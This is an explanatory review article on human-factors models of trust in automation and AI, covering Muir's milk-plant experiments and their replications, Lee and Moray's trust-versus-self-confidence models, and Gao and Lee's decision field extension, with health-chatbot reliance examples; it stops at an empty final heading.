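# Psychological and human factors models of trust in automation and AI

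## What the models try to explain

Models of trust in automation try to explain why people trust some machines and distrust others, and what people do as a result. Researchers in psychology and human factors have built these models since the 1980s. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment that suits them. The early models dealt with autopilots and industrial plant controllers. Much of the current work is on whether the same ideas apply to AI, and to chatbots in particular.

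Accidents led researchers to ask why people rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, and it begins with examples of both problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

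### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a woman who takes a prescription drug every day catches a cold and asks a chatbot whether a supermarket remedy is safe to take with it. The chatbot says it is. Her *trust* is her attitude, meaning how far she expects the chatbot to help her get over the cold without harm. Her *reliance* is what she does, either taking the remedy or calling a pharmacist instead. The chatbot's *trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that would warrant her trust, such as accuracy about drugs. She can't observe these qualities directly, so she has to judge them, and her judgment, which researchers call perceived trustworthiness, can be wrong.

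Trustworthiness can also differ from one kind of question to the next. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* asked two chatbots four common patient questions about 20 cancer drugs, and the answers had a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. Another system did much worse on drug interactions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked it to report only serious interactions. It produced 726 alerts, and for 349 of them UpToDate, an interaction checker that hospitals use, listed no interaction. UpToDate is fallible, so not all 349 are necessarily errors, but someone who had learned to trust a chatbot on side effects would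 have had poor grounds for extending that trust to interactions.

Trust and reliance go together up to a point. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, and 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year. Of these users, 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, against 18% of people who had not used them in this way. Roughly three in ten users had therefore consulted an AI tool without reporting that much trust. The poll cannot show whether people consult a chatbot because they trust it or come to trust it because its answers seemed good.

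*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) shows a sharper separation between trust and reliance in a survey of 297 crowd workers. Trust varied little between search engines, health websites, chatbots and other online sources. Yet only 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The chatbot sample was small, and chatbot use has grown quickly since. Still, if trust and reliance were the same thing, it would be hard to explain why people trusted these sources roughly equally but relied on them unequally.

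*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, repeats a warning from reviews of the field against treating people's observed dependence on a system as a measure of its trustworthiness. For example, the fact that millions of people ask chatbots about their medicines does not show that the chatbots deserve that reliance.

### Why the definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability

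Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The agent may be a machine or another human acting on the person's behalf.

The definition includes uncertainty because people need trust when their knowledge is incomplete. A pharmacist with the same cold could check the chatbot's answer against what she already knew, and would hardly need to trust it. Lee and See describe trust as a replacement for supervision when direct observation is impractical, and as a guide to reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely. Trust also tends to matter less in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures, because people there can mostly predict what will happen.

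The condition of vulnerability comes from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party, and theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. If the remedy were a boiled sweet, it would make no difference whether the woman believed the chatbot or ignored it. With a real drug, she puts herself at risk by relying on its advice, and hands over some of the responsibility for her own safety.

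Lee and See kept vulnerability in their definition of trust but dropped willingness, which is an intention. Other researchers had gone further and defined trust as a kind of behaviour. To separate these concepts, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Anyone who defines trust as reliance cannot ask whether trust causes reliance, and will mistake the effects of other things for effects of trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is not worth the effort.

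People also rely on systems they do not trust much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, point out that people may have to rely on a system. The KFF poll suggests how this happens with health advice. Among those who had used AI for it, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

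### Misuse, disuse and the four outcomes

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. "Misuse" in this sense doesn't imply bad intent, unlike the "misuse" of AI by criminals.

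For the woman with the cold, the chatbot's answer is either right or wrong, and she either follows it or does not:

| | She takes the remedy | She does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot is right: the combination is safe** | Her cold eases; appropriate reliance | She puts up with the cold for nothing; disuse |
| **The chatbot is wrong: the drugs interact** | She may come to harm; misuse | She avoids the harm; appropriate rejection |

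Research on AI usually calls the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not, which is much harder than having the right amount of trust. If the chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who follows every answer commits ten acts of misuse, while a user who ignores every answer commits 90 acts of disuse. To do better than the first user, a person needs some idea of which answers are wrong. Good *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, is not enough for this, because someone can know that the chatbot is right exactly 90% of the time and still have no idea whether a particular answer is correct.

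General warnings may not help people judge when to rely on AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer under a chatbot's health answers, while the others first read a set of cards describing the risks. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but they did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment measured confidence rather than choices, so reliance may have improved without people noticing. But if a warning only makes people follow advice less often, regardless of its quality, it reduces misuse and increases disuse.

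The table also leaves out what the woman would have done without the chatbot. If she already meant to take the remedy, she agreed with the chatbot but may not have been influenced by it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance by comparing the final decision with the correctness of the advice, which cannot distinguish influence from coincidence. Another ten used a newer approach, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. For cases where the person and the machine disagree, it measures how often people who began with the wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with the right answer kept it despite incorrect advice. This approach requires participants to give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. That is often unrealistic outside the laboratory, because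 many people ask a chatbot when they have no answer of their own.

Surveys of real use have a different gap, which makes misuse and disuse hard to count. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports on a Korea Consumer Agency survey of 500 adults who had used AI to buy or take medicines or supplements. Of these, 110 had stopped or changed a prescription drug without consulting a medical professional, and 56 of the 110 reported ill effects such as a worsening of their condition. Some of this is surely misuse, but it is impossible to tell how much, because the reported figures cover what people did and how they fared, not whether the advice each of them followed was correct. Disuse is even harder to count this way, because a person who ignored sound advice has no side effect to report and may never learn that the advice was sound.

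### Relying on silence and complying with alarms

Unlike the systems discussed so far, many automated systems give no answer most of the time. A pharmacist's drug interaction checker, for example, raises an alert for only a few prescriptions, and the pharmacist has to decide how to respond both to an alert and to its absence. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished these two responses. *Compliance* is acting when the system raises an alarm, and *reliance*, in this narrow sense, is refraining from action as long as there is no alarm. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by giving the carburettor no thought while the warning is off.

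The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students used a warning indicator to help them look for a visual signal. They only partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

A person may need different levels of trust in a system's alerts and in its silence. Imagine a checker that catches 99% of dangerous prescriptions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, when one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 prescriptions, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about one alert in 51 is genuine. Of the 94,906 prescriptions that pass without an alert, just one is dangerous. The pharmacist has excellent reason to rely on the checker's silence and fair reason to be sceptical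 of any given alert. A questionnaire that asked only how much she trusted the checker would not distinguish between the two.

Parasuraman and Riley saw frequent false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, so false alarms far outnumber true ones and people start to ignore them all. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real dangers.

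Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" in the wider sense of acting on whatever a system produces. The narrower sense is still useful for chatbots because their omissions are easy to misread. A checker that shows no alert has compared every drug on the patient's list with its database, but a chatbot that recommends a cold remedy without mentioning an interaction may never have had the list. The Korea Daily reported that, in the Korean agency's inspection, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without finding out what other medicines the person was taking.

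### Automation for one task and generative AI

Researchers built most of the older trust models for automation like the checker, which does one job and has limits that users can learn. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, note that software of this kind performs perfectly on the interactions in its own database. Generative AI, meaning systems such as large language models that produce text, images or other content on request, has no such boundary. It will attempt almost any question, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. Blotske and colleagues put each test case to three language models nine times and measured how consistently they reached the right answer. The models scored between 31% and 43% when judging the severity of an interaction between two drugs, and between 74% and 94% when they only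 had to pick which of two drugs interacted with a third. These were small or ageing models, and newer ones may well be steadier, but the makers of consumer chatbots also replace the underlying models every few months. When *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested three popular chatbots in July 2026, the oldest model dated from February and the newest from the end of June. The stakes also vary, since one chatbot may explain a test report, advise on medication and keep a lonely person company. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants were on average more comfortable with a chatbot than with web search for companionship, whatever warnings they had read, but for medical questions the warnings moved them towards search. Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is therefore less definite than asking whether they trust an autopilot, because the question leaves open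 which task, and even which version, is meant.

For either kind of machine, models of trust try to answer three questions. The first is what causes trust. The woman's attitude might come from the chatbot's record, its manner, its maker's reputation or her own disposition. The second is how trust changes, for instance after she finds a mistake, and whether a run of good answers can restore it. The third is when trust leads to reliance, and when something else, such as her confidence in her own judgment or the price of a doctor's appointment, determines whether she relies on the chatbot.

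## Muir's first theory of trust in machines

Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, published the first detailed theory of trust in machines in 1987 and a fuller version in 1994. She wanted to explain how people who oversee an automated plant decide when to leave the automation alone and when to take over.

Human factors researchers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. The automation runs a process, and a person starts, watches and adjusts it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so want to eliminate the role, but still expect the operator to step in when conditions become abnormal. To do that, operators have to judge whether the automation is working properly. They can reject automation that works, as the paper-mill workers did with useful controllers, or rely on automation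 that has failed, as the ship's crew did with a broken navigation system.

Engineers could measure a controller's reliability, but operators act on what they believe about it. Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with suggesting that trust might guide how people deal with automation much as it guides how they deal with one another. Sheridan also chaired the National Research Council's *Workshop on Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, whose members included Neville Moray, later Muir's co-author. Sheridan's suggestion did not explain what trust in a machine consists of or how an operator comes to have it, so Muir turned to research on trust between people.

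### What people expect, and why they expect it

Muir took half of her theory from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who argued in 1983 that trust consists of expectations. Barber distinguished three kinds, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. *Persistence* is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. *Technical competence* is the expectation that people can do their jobs. *Fiduciary responsibility* is the expectation that they will put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. For example, a surgical patient expects her body to respond normally to the anaesthetic, and she expects the surgeon to be skilled and not to have recommended the operation just for the fee.

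The other half came from the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied couples. In 1985 they proposed that the basis of trust changes as a relationship matures. At first it is *predictability*, or how consistently the partner behaves. Next it is *dependability*, trust in the partner's character rather than in particular acts. Finally it is *faith*, confidence that goes beyond the evidence to situations the couple have never faced. A woman may notice early on that her partner phones when he says he will, later conclude that he is a reliable person, and eventually feel sure that he would look after her if she fell seriously ill.

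People seem to distinguish these three kinds of trust. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a later dissertation with 605 participants, found the same three factors in answers to the couples' questionnaire. The evidence for the order in which they develop is weaker, because Rempel and colleagues surveyed established couples and did not follow them from the start of their relationships.

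Muir made a grid by crossing Barber's categories, which describe what a person expects, with the three stages, which describe what the expectation is based on. Her entries are abstract, so the version below applies them to the automatic pump in a dairy, the machine she used in her experiments.

| | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
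| **Persistence** | Steam has always heated milk in the same way | Heating follows physical laws | Those laws will still hold tomorrow |
| **Technical competence** | The pump has delivered the flow the operator asked for | It is a reliable pump | It will stay reliable, even in conditions the operator has not seen |
| **Fiduciary responsibility** | The pump has kept the right amount of milk in the vat | It is the sort of pump that does the job its designers gave it | It will go on doing that job |

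The bottom row, responsibility, fits machines least well. A surgeon can put a patient's interests before his own, but a pump has no interests. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so an operator can at least ask what the designers built it to do. In Muir's questionnaire, the responsibility question was similarly about whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system. The competence question was about whether it produced the requested flow. This wording keeps little of Barber's moral duty and makes the two expectations close in meaning.

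Muir predicted that trust in a new machine would develop in the same order as trust between partners, from predictability through dependability to faith.

### The milk plant experiments

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments that tested the theory on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In Jieun Lee's later rebuild of the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator sets the heater's steam by hand but can either type in the pump's flow rate or switch on an automatic mode that matches the pump to the incoming milk. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

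The original participants were graduate students. Those in the first experiment had experience of process control or thermodynamics, and those in the second came from engineering. According to Jieun Lee's comparison of the studies, the original sample was six men, who trained for at least seven sessions and had to score at least 80% before the main experiment.

Muir and Moray gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made it run at a different rate from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen misreport the rate. Each could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine combinations. In the rebuilt version, a constant fault adds 10%, while a variable control fault scatters the flow at random around the target, with a standard deviation of 2%. Operators can learn to correct a constant fault, for instance by asking for 20 litres a second when they want 22, but they cannot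 correct one that changes at random. The operators rated the pump on 100-millimetre lines, with separate questions for competence, responsibility, predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust.

Participants in Muir and Moray's experiments trusted the pump most when it was accurate, less when its fault was constant and least when its fault was variable. Lee and See explain that trust can grow despite a systematic fault if people find a way to work around it, so a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one. Any sign of incompetence lowered participants' trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Competence accounted for overall trust better than Barber's other expectations did.

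Jieun Lee repeated the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. Some participants crashed the plant, which left nine people in the first analysis and ten in the second. In both replications, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did. In the first replication, ratings of responsibility accounted for 76% of the variation in overall trust across all conditions, and ratings of competence accounted for 62%.

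How people used the pump may explain some of this difference. In manual mode the operator asks for a flow rate and sees whether the pump delivers it, which is what the competence question was about. In automatic mode the operator doesn't request a flow rate, and the obvious thing to check is whether the vat stays at the right level, which was part of the responsibility question. Muir and Moray's operators used automatic mode only 12% of the time, compared with 64% in the first replication. Within that replication, competence was the better predictor for the three people who used only manual mode, and responsibility was better for the three who used only automatic mode. The second replication fits this explanation less well, because its operators used automatic mode just 27% of the time and responsibility was still the better predictor. The two questions were similar enough that both results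 support the broader claim that operators trust a machine according to how well they think it works.

Operators' beliefs about how well a pump works can differ from how well it actually works. In the first replication, average trust fell from 83 out of 100 with an accurate display to 75 with a variable one. The constant control fault harmed production most, reducing scores to about 91%, compared with about 95% in the other control conditions, but control faults had no reliable overall effect on trust. In the second replication, trust again varied with the display, and production with the control fault. An operator who relies on the display may therefore lose trust in a pump that works and keep trusting one that wastes milk.

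### Trust, use and monitoring

Muir and Moray found a strong positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. When operators distrusted the automation, they preferred to do the job by hand. This suggested that designers could use trust ratings to predict how people would divide work between themselves and a machine.

The replications give much weaker support. In the first, the correlation between overall trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. In the second it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Even the 0.31 should be treated with caution, because the 324 ratings behind it came from only nine people. Six of them stuck to one mode throughout, so their use could not rise and fall with their trust from one run to the next. Something besides trust must have influenced their choice, and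 Lee and Moray's experiments in the early 1990s had already suggested that confidence in one's own skill might be such an influence.

Muir and Moray's operators also monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, and John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that operators checked untrusted automation more often. Monitoring trusted automation less is not necessarily complacent, because monitoring takes time and attention, and Moray later argued that a good operator weighs these demands against the chance of a failure.

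Badly calibrated trust can be hard to correct. Operators who trust a faulty pump too much will look at it less, so they may miss the faults that would correct their opinion. Lee and See point out that people can observe this kind of automation only while they are using it, so an operator who trusts a good pump too little and switches to manual control sees nothing that would restore trust.

### How far distrust spread

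Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, they found no significant effect on ratings of the three-way valve.

Jieun Lee's second replication gives some support for the spread of distrust within the pump. When the display was variable, trust in the pump's control fell from 81 to 69, even though the display did not directly affect how the pump ran. There was only weak evidence that control faults reduced trust in the display. The first replication found no significant spread.

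Operators may lower both ratings because one fault makes them doubt the whole pump, or because they cannot tell which function is at fault. If the display shows 20 litres a second, then 21, then 19, either the pump or the display may be erratic. In the first replication, nine of the 12 participants noticed errors but could not say how control errors differed from display errors. It was therefore reasonable for them to doubt both functions, and their doubt is little evidence that distrust had spread from a faulty function to a sound one.

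The same consideration may explain why distrust did not spread beyond the pump. Muir and Moray's operators had spent many hours learning the plant, and knew the pump and the valve as separate machines with separate jobs. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describes how people learn a system's division into components from its interface and from using it. Someone who has not learned this has no basis for distrusting only one component. Distrust may therefore stay local when trained operators use visibly separate machines, but spread when a newcomer sees a single product.

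### Whether faith comes first

Muir and Moray found that faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Muir had expected the reverse, with predictability mattering first and faith last.

The analysis compared the operators with one another at several points and identified the rating most closely related to overall trust. Early on, the operators who trusted the pump were those who expected it to cope with future conditions, while later they were those who found its behaviour predictable. This does not mean that operators began with great faith in the pump.

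Lee and See argue that the order depends on what people know at the time. People have no description of a new partner to rely on, so they have to begin by watching how the partner behaves. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of its behaviour, so they could base their trust on its stated purpose. Lee and See cite a similar effect with television sets, where people thought a set that showed only news gave them better content than one that showed everything. On this view, predictability, dependability and faith are different grounds for trust rather than stages, and people use whichever they have information about.

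A written description is not enough to put faith first, since participants in Jieun Lee's replications also began with a detailed manual and it did not have that effect. In the first replication, dependability was the best predictor at all four points and by itself accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in overall trust. Faith accounted for 45% after people first used the automatic mode and 26% by the end of training. In the second, dependability led at three of the points and faith led only at the end of training, which is closer to Muir's prediction than to her result. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2021 article on this work as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*.

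A driving experiment in the same thesis gives more support to Lee and See's general point. Some drivers read a detailed account of an automated car's possible failures, while others read only a general description. Before anyone had driven, trust was related to all three ratings among drivers who had read the detailed account, but only to dependability and faith among the others. What people read therefore changed the basis of their trust, though dependability remained the strongest predictor for both groups.

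Jieun Lee suggests that people may now start with an idea of how dependable automation is, because it was unfamiliar in the 1980s and is now widespread. That is possible, but the replications also differed from the original in other ways, any of which could have affected the result. The participants were Japanese rather than Canadian, answered in Japanese, and received no bonus, and the pump's default flow rate may have been lower.

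The original study may also have been too small to establish any order. If the early result rests on six people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold, and one unusual operator can change which of three related ratings comes first. The replications were not much larger. Jieun Lee calculated that ten people would be enough to detect a link between faith and trust as strong as the original, but estimates from tiny samples are often too high, and only nine people remained in the first analysis. At two of that analysis's four points, dependability and predictability were also too closely correlated to be properly separated.

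Dependability may have correlated most strongly with overall trust partly because of how the questions were worded. Participants rated how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is nearly the same as rating how far they trusted it. The faith question, about whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, is less similar to a question about overall trust. If the dependability and trust questions measured nearly the same thing, the strong correlation between them is weak evidence about how trust develops.

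Evidence from real workplaces does not settle the order in which trust develops either. In Zuboff's study of workers adapting to new technology, which Lee and See describe, trust began with trial and error, then came to rest on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith, much as Muir had predicted. But Jieun Lee notes that predictability mattered to professional rail operators, who face the consequences of small errors. The students in Muir and Moray's simulated milk plant could lose only a bonus, so they had little of the vulnerability that makes trust important.

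## Trust versus self-confidence in the decision to use automation

In Jieun Lee's replications, trust alone explained little of how much people used the pump's automatic mode. John Lee and Neville Moray had already suggested that operators choosing between automatic and manual control weigh their trust in the automation against their *self-confidence*, the belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. An operator who doubts a controller may therefore use it anyway if she expects to do worse herself, and one who trusts it may leave it off if she expects to do better.

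In their 1992 paper, *Trust, control strategies, and allocation of function in human–machine systems*, Lee and Moray modelled how trust rises and falls. In their 1994 paper, they added self-confidence and modelled the decision to use automation.

### How trust changes after a fault

Participants in the 1992 experiment ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. The faults made the plant's actual values differ from the operator's settings. A 20% fault, for example, caused a difference of about 20% on average, with some random variation.

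Lee and Moray first tried to predict trust from the current trial alone. Faults and performance both mattered, but a model of this kind leaves out anything that operators remember. They therefore fitted a time-series model, which also includes values from the previous trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that both Lee and Moray reviewed, give the fitted values. Multiplied out, the equation is:

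T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust at the end of the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust one trial earlier.
- P is the performance of the operator and the automation together, as a percentage of the best possible.
- F is the size of the fault, coded 1 for 15%, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30% and 4 for 35%.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

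A rise of ten percentage points in performance adds 0.62 to trust in the same trial, and each step up in the fault code subtracts 0.74. A fault in the previous trial has already lowered T(t−1), and the first term carries 57% of that loss into the current trial. The F(t−1) term has a plus sign because it cancels part of this carried-over loss, so the earlier fault still lowers trust overall.

In an invented example using Lee and Moray's coefficients, an operator's trust is steady at 8, with no faults and performance at about 70%. Then one trial has a 30% fault, and performance falls to 50%. The fault lowers trust by 2.22 and the poorer performance lowers it by another 1.24, to about 4.5. If everything then returns to normal, trust rises to 7.2 after one good trial, 7.5 after two and 7.7 after three. Trust recovers most of the loss in the first good trial, but each later trial closes only 43%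 of the remaining gap.

Trust recovers gradually in this model because each rating starts from the operator's previous one. Lee and Moray found that adding faults and performance from two or three trials back did not improve the model's fit. Older faults still have an effect, but only because they lowered the trust that the operator carried forward. A continuing fault also takes time to have its full effect. If performance stays constant, a lasting 30% fault lowers trust by 2.2 points in the first trial and eventually by a total of 3.1.

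The equation cannot account for a permanent loss of trust. Once faults stop and performance recovers fully, the calculated trust always returns to its old level. But Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that trust in the 1992 experiment did not fully recover when the pump's automation improved. The equation also doesn't cap trust at the scale's maximum of 10. With perfect performance and no faults, the calculated trust settles at 11.4.

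Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it requires experiment-specific measures of faults and performance. Raeth and Reising ran into the second problem when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots, and had to invent codes for faults outside the original range. They also added a term for danger because Victor Riley's experiments suggested that people rely less on unreliable automation when errors would be more serious. They tested the result on simulated pilots.

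### Comparing trust with self-confidence

In the 1994 study, operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it did not. Two other things affected the choice. One was inertia, since operators tended to stay with the mode they had been using. The other was individual bias, a person's standing preference for one mode. In simplified form, the model is:

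U(t) = φ U(t−1) + A [T(t) − SC(t)] + B + a(t)

Here U is the share of a trial that the operator spends in automatic mode, and SC is self-confidence. The constant φ sets how strongly past use affects current use, A is the weight on the difference between trust and self-confidence, and B is the operator's bias.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's dissertation, a model of this type accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the model's bias for each operator matched that operator's general attitude to automation. But these percentages are for the whole model, which also includes previous use. If people rarely change mode, for whatever reason, their previous use predicts their present use very well. The separate biases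 also absorb any stable differences between operators. The comparison of trust with self-confidence may therefore explain much less than 60.9% of the variance on its own.

A straight line also describes the choice poorly, because operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. Lee and Moray found that an S-shaped logistic curve fitted better. If D is trust minus self-confidence, the probability p of choosing automatic control is:

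p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − b)))

The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of D at which the operator is equally likely to choose either mode. The table below uses invented values, k = 1.5 and b = 0, for two imaginary operators. Both go through the fault described earlier, so their trust falls from 8 to 4.5 and then recovers. One rates her self-confidence at 7 throughout, and the other at 4.

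| | Trust | Chance of choosing automatic, self-confidence 7 | Chance of choosing automatic, self-confidence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 82% | over 99% |
| After the faulty trial | 4.5 | 2% | 69% |
| After one good trial | 7.2 | 57% | over 99% |
| After two good trials | 7.5 | 69% | over 99% |
| After three good trials | 7.7 | 75% | over 99% |

After the same fault and the same loss of trust, the first operator will almost certainly switch to manual control, while the second will probably keep using the automation. Someone who knew only their trust ratings could not explain the difference. The example leaves out inertia, which would make both operators slower to switch and the first one slower to switch back.

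The model also shows how people whose trust in a system is well calibrated can still misuse it if their self-confidence is poorly calibrated. For example, a woman who would answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly might think she would get only 60 right. If she knows that a chatbot would get 70 right and so lets it answer all of them, she will get ten more wrong than she would have alone.

Self-confidence does not always have a detectable effect on the use of automation. In a simulated airport security task, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and could use an automatic screener. People who trusted the screener more used it more, but self-efficacy had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with trust. Gao and Lee treat self-efficacy as an enduring trait and self-confidence as a state that changes from moment to moment. On that view, a rating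 of the trait could miss a drop in confidence just after a mistake, which is when people would change their minds under Lee and Moray's model. The effect of trust may also depend on whether the partner is a human or a machine, since *The dynamics of trust* reports a weaker link between trust and task allocation when the partner was human.

### Where the inertia comes from

Lee and Moray included inertia in their equations to fit the data. Gao and Lee wanted to derive it from how people make decisions. They began with decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993. In this theory, a person facing a choice thinks about one possible outcome after another. An operator might picture the automation failing, which favours manual control, and then picture her own attempt going wrong, which favours the automation. Her preference shifts a little with each thought,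 and she decides once it passes a threshold.

The original theory deals with a single decision. A plant operator decides repeatedly, and each decision affects what she sees before the next one. Gao and Lee therefore extended the theory into a cycle:

1. The operator updates her beliefs about how capable the automation is and how capable she is by hand. Where she can see evidence, her belief moves towards the truth. Where she cannot, it drifts back towards what she believed at the start.
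2. Her trust moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation: T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s B(n) + ε. B is the belief, s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust changes, and ε is random variation. Self-confidence follows her belief about her own ability in the same way.
3. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence.
4. If she is using the automation, she switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ. If she is using manual control, she switches back when it rises above θ. Otherwise she stays where she is.

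This cycle produces inertia in two ways. First, trust changes more slowly than belief. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, so if a belief drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and stays there, trust falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.375. Second, people switch modes only when their preference for the other mode exceeds the threshold θ, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27. An operator with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6 has a preference of only 0.2 for automation, so she stays in whichever mode she is already using, automatic or manual.

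Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who had run a similar juice plant. Each person completed ten trials with growing faults in automatic control and ten with growing faults in manual control, and half had the automatic faults first. Half the participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard unrelated noise. With 100 simulated operators, the model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in how people divided their time in the four conditions. However, Gao and Lee fitted some of the model's settings to these same data, so the figures don't show how well it would predict another experiment.

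Their checks on individual settings suggest that the threshold matters more than how slowly trust changes. In the best-fitting condition, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79% to 6%, while letting trust follow belief immediately reduced it only to 77%. Beliefs still took time to change in that simulation, so some delay remained, but the data support a reluctance to switch much more strongly than a lag in trust itself.

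A threshold may also help explain why most operators in Jieun Lee's first replication never changed mode. An operator's trust can change a lot without moving her preference past the point where she would switch. Her trust ratings would then be almost unrelated to her use of the pump, even if a larger loss of trust would have made her turn it off.

Gao and Lee also suggest why trust recovers fully in some experiments but not in others. People can observe some automation, such as the pump in the milk plant, only while they are using it, but an air traffic controller can see a radar's performance even when she doesn't act on its information. In the simulations, operators behaved the same way with both kinds of automation until a fault ended. After that, those who could still observe the automation went back to it sooner. The others got no new evidence while they worked by hand, so their belief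 could only drift back towards their initial one. A person who gives up on a chatbot after a bad answer is in a similar position, because she won't find out that a later version is better unless she tries it.

### Confidence in AI and in oneself

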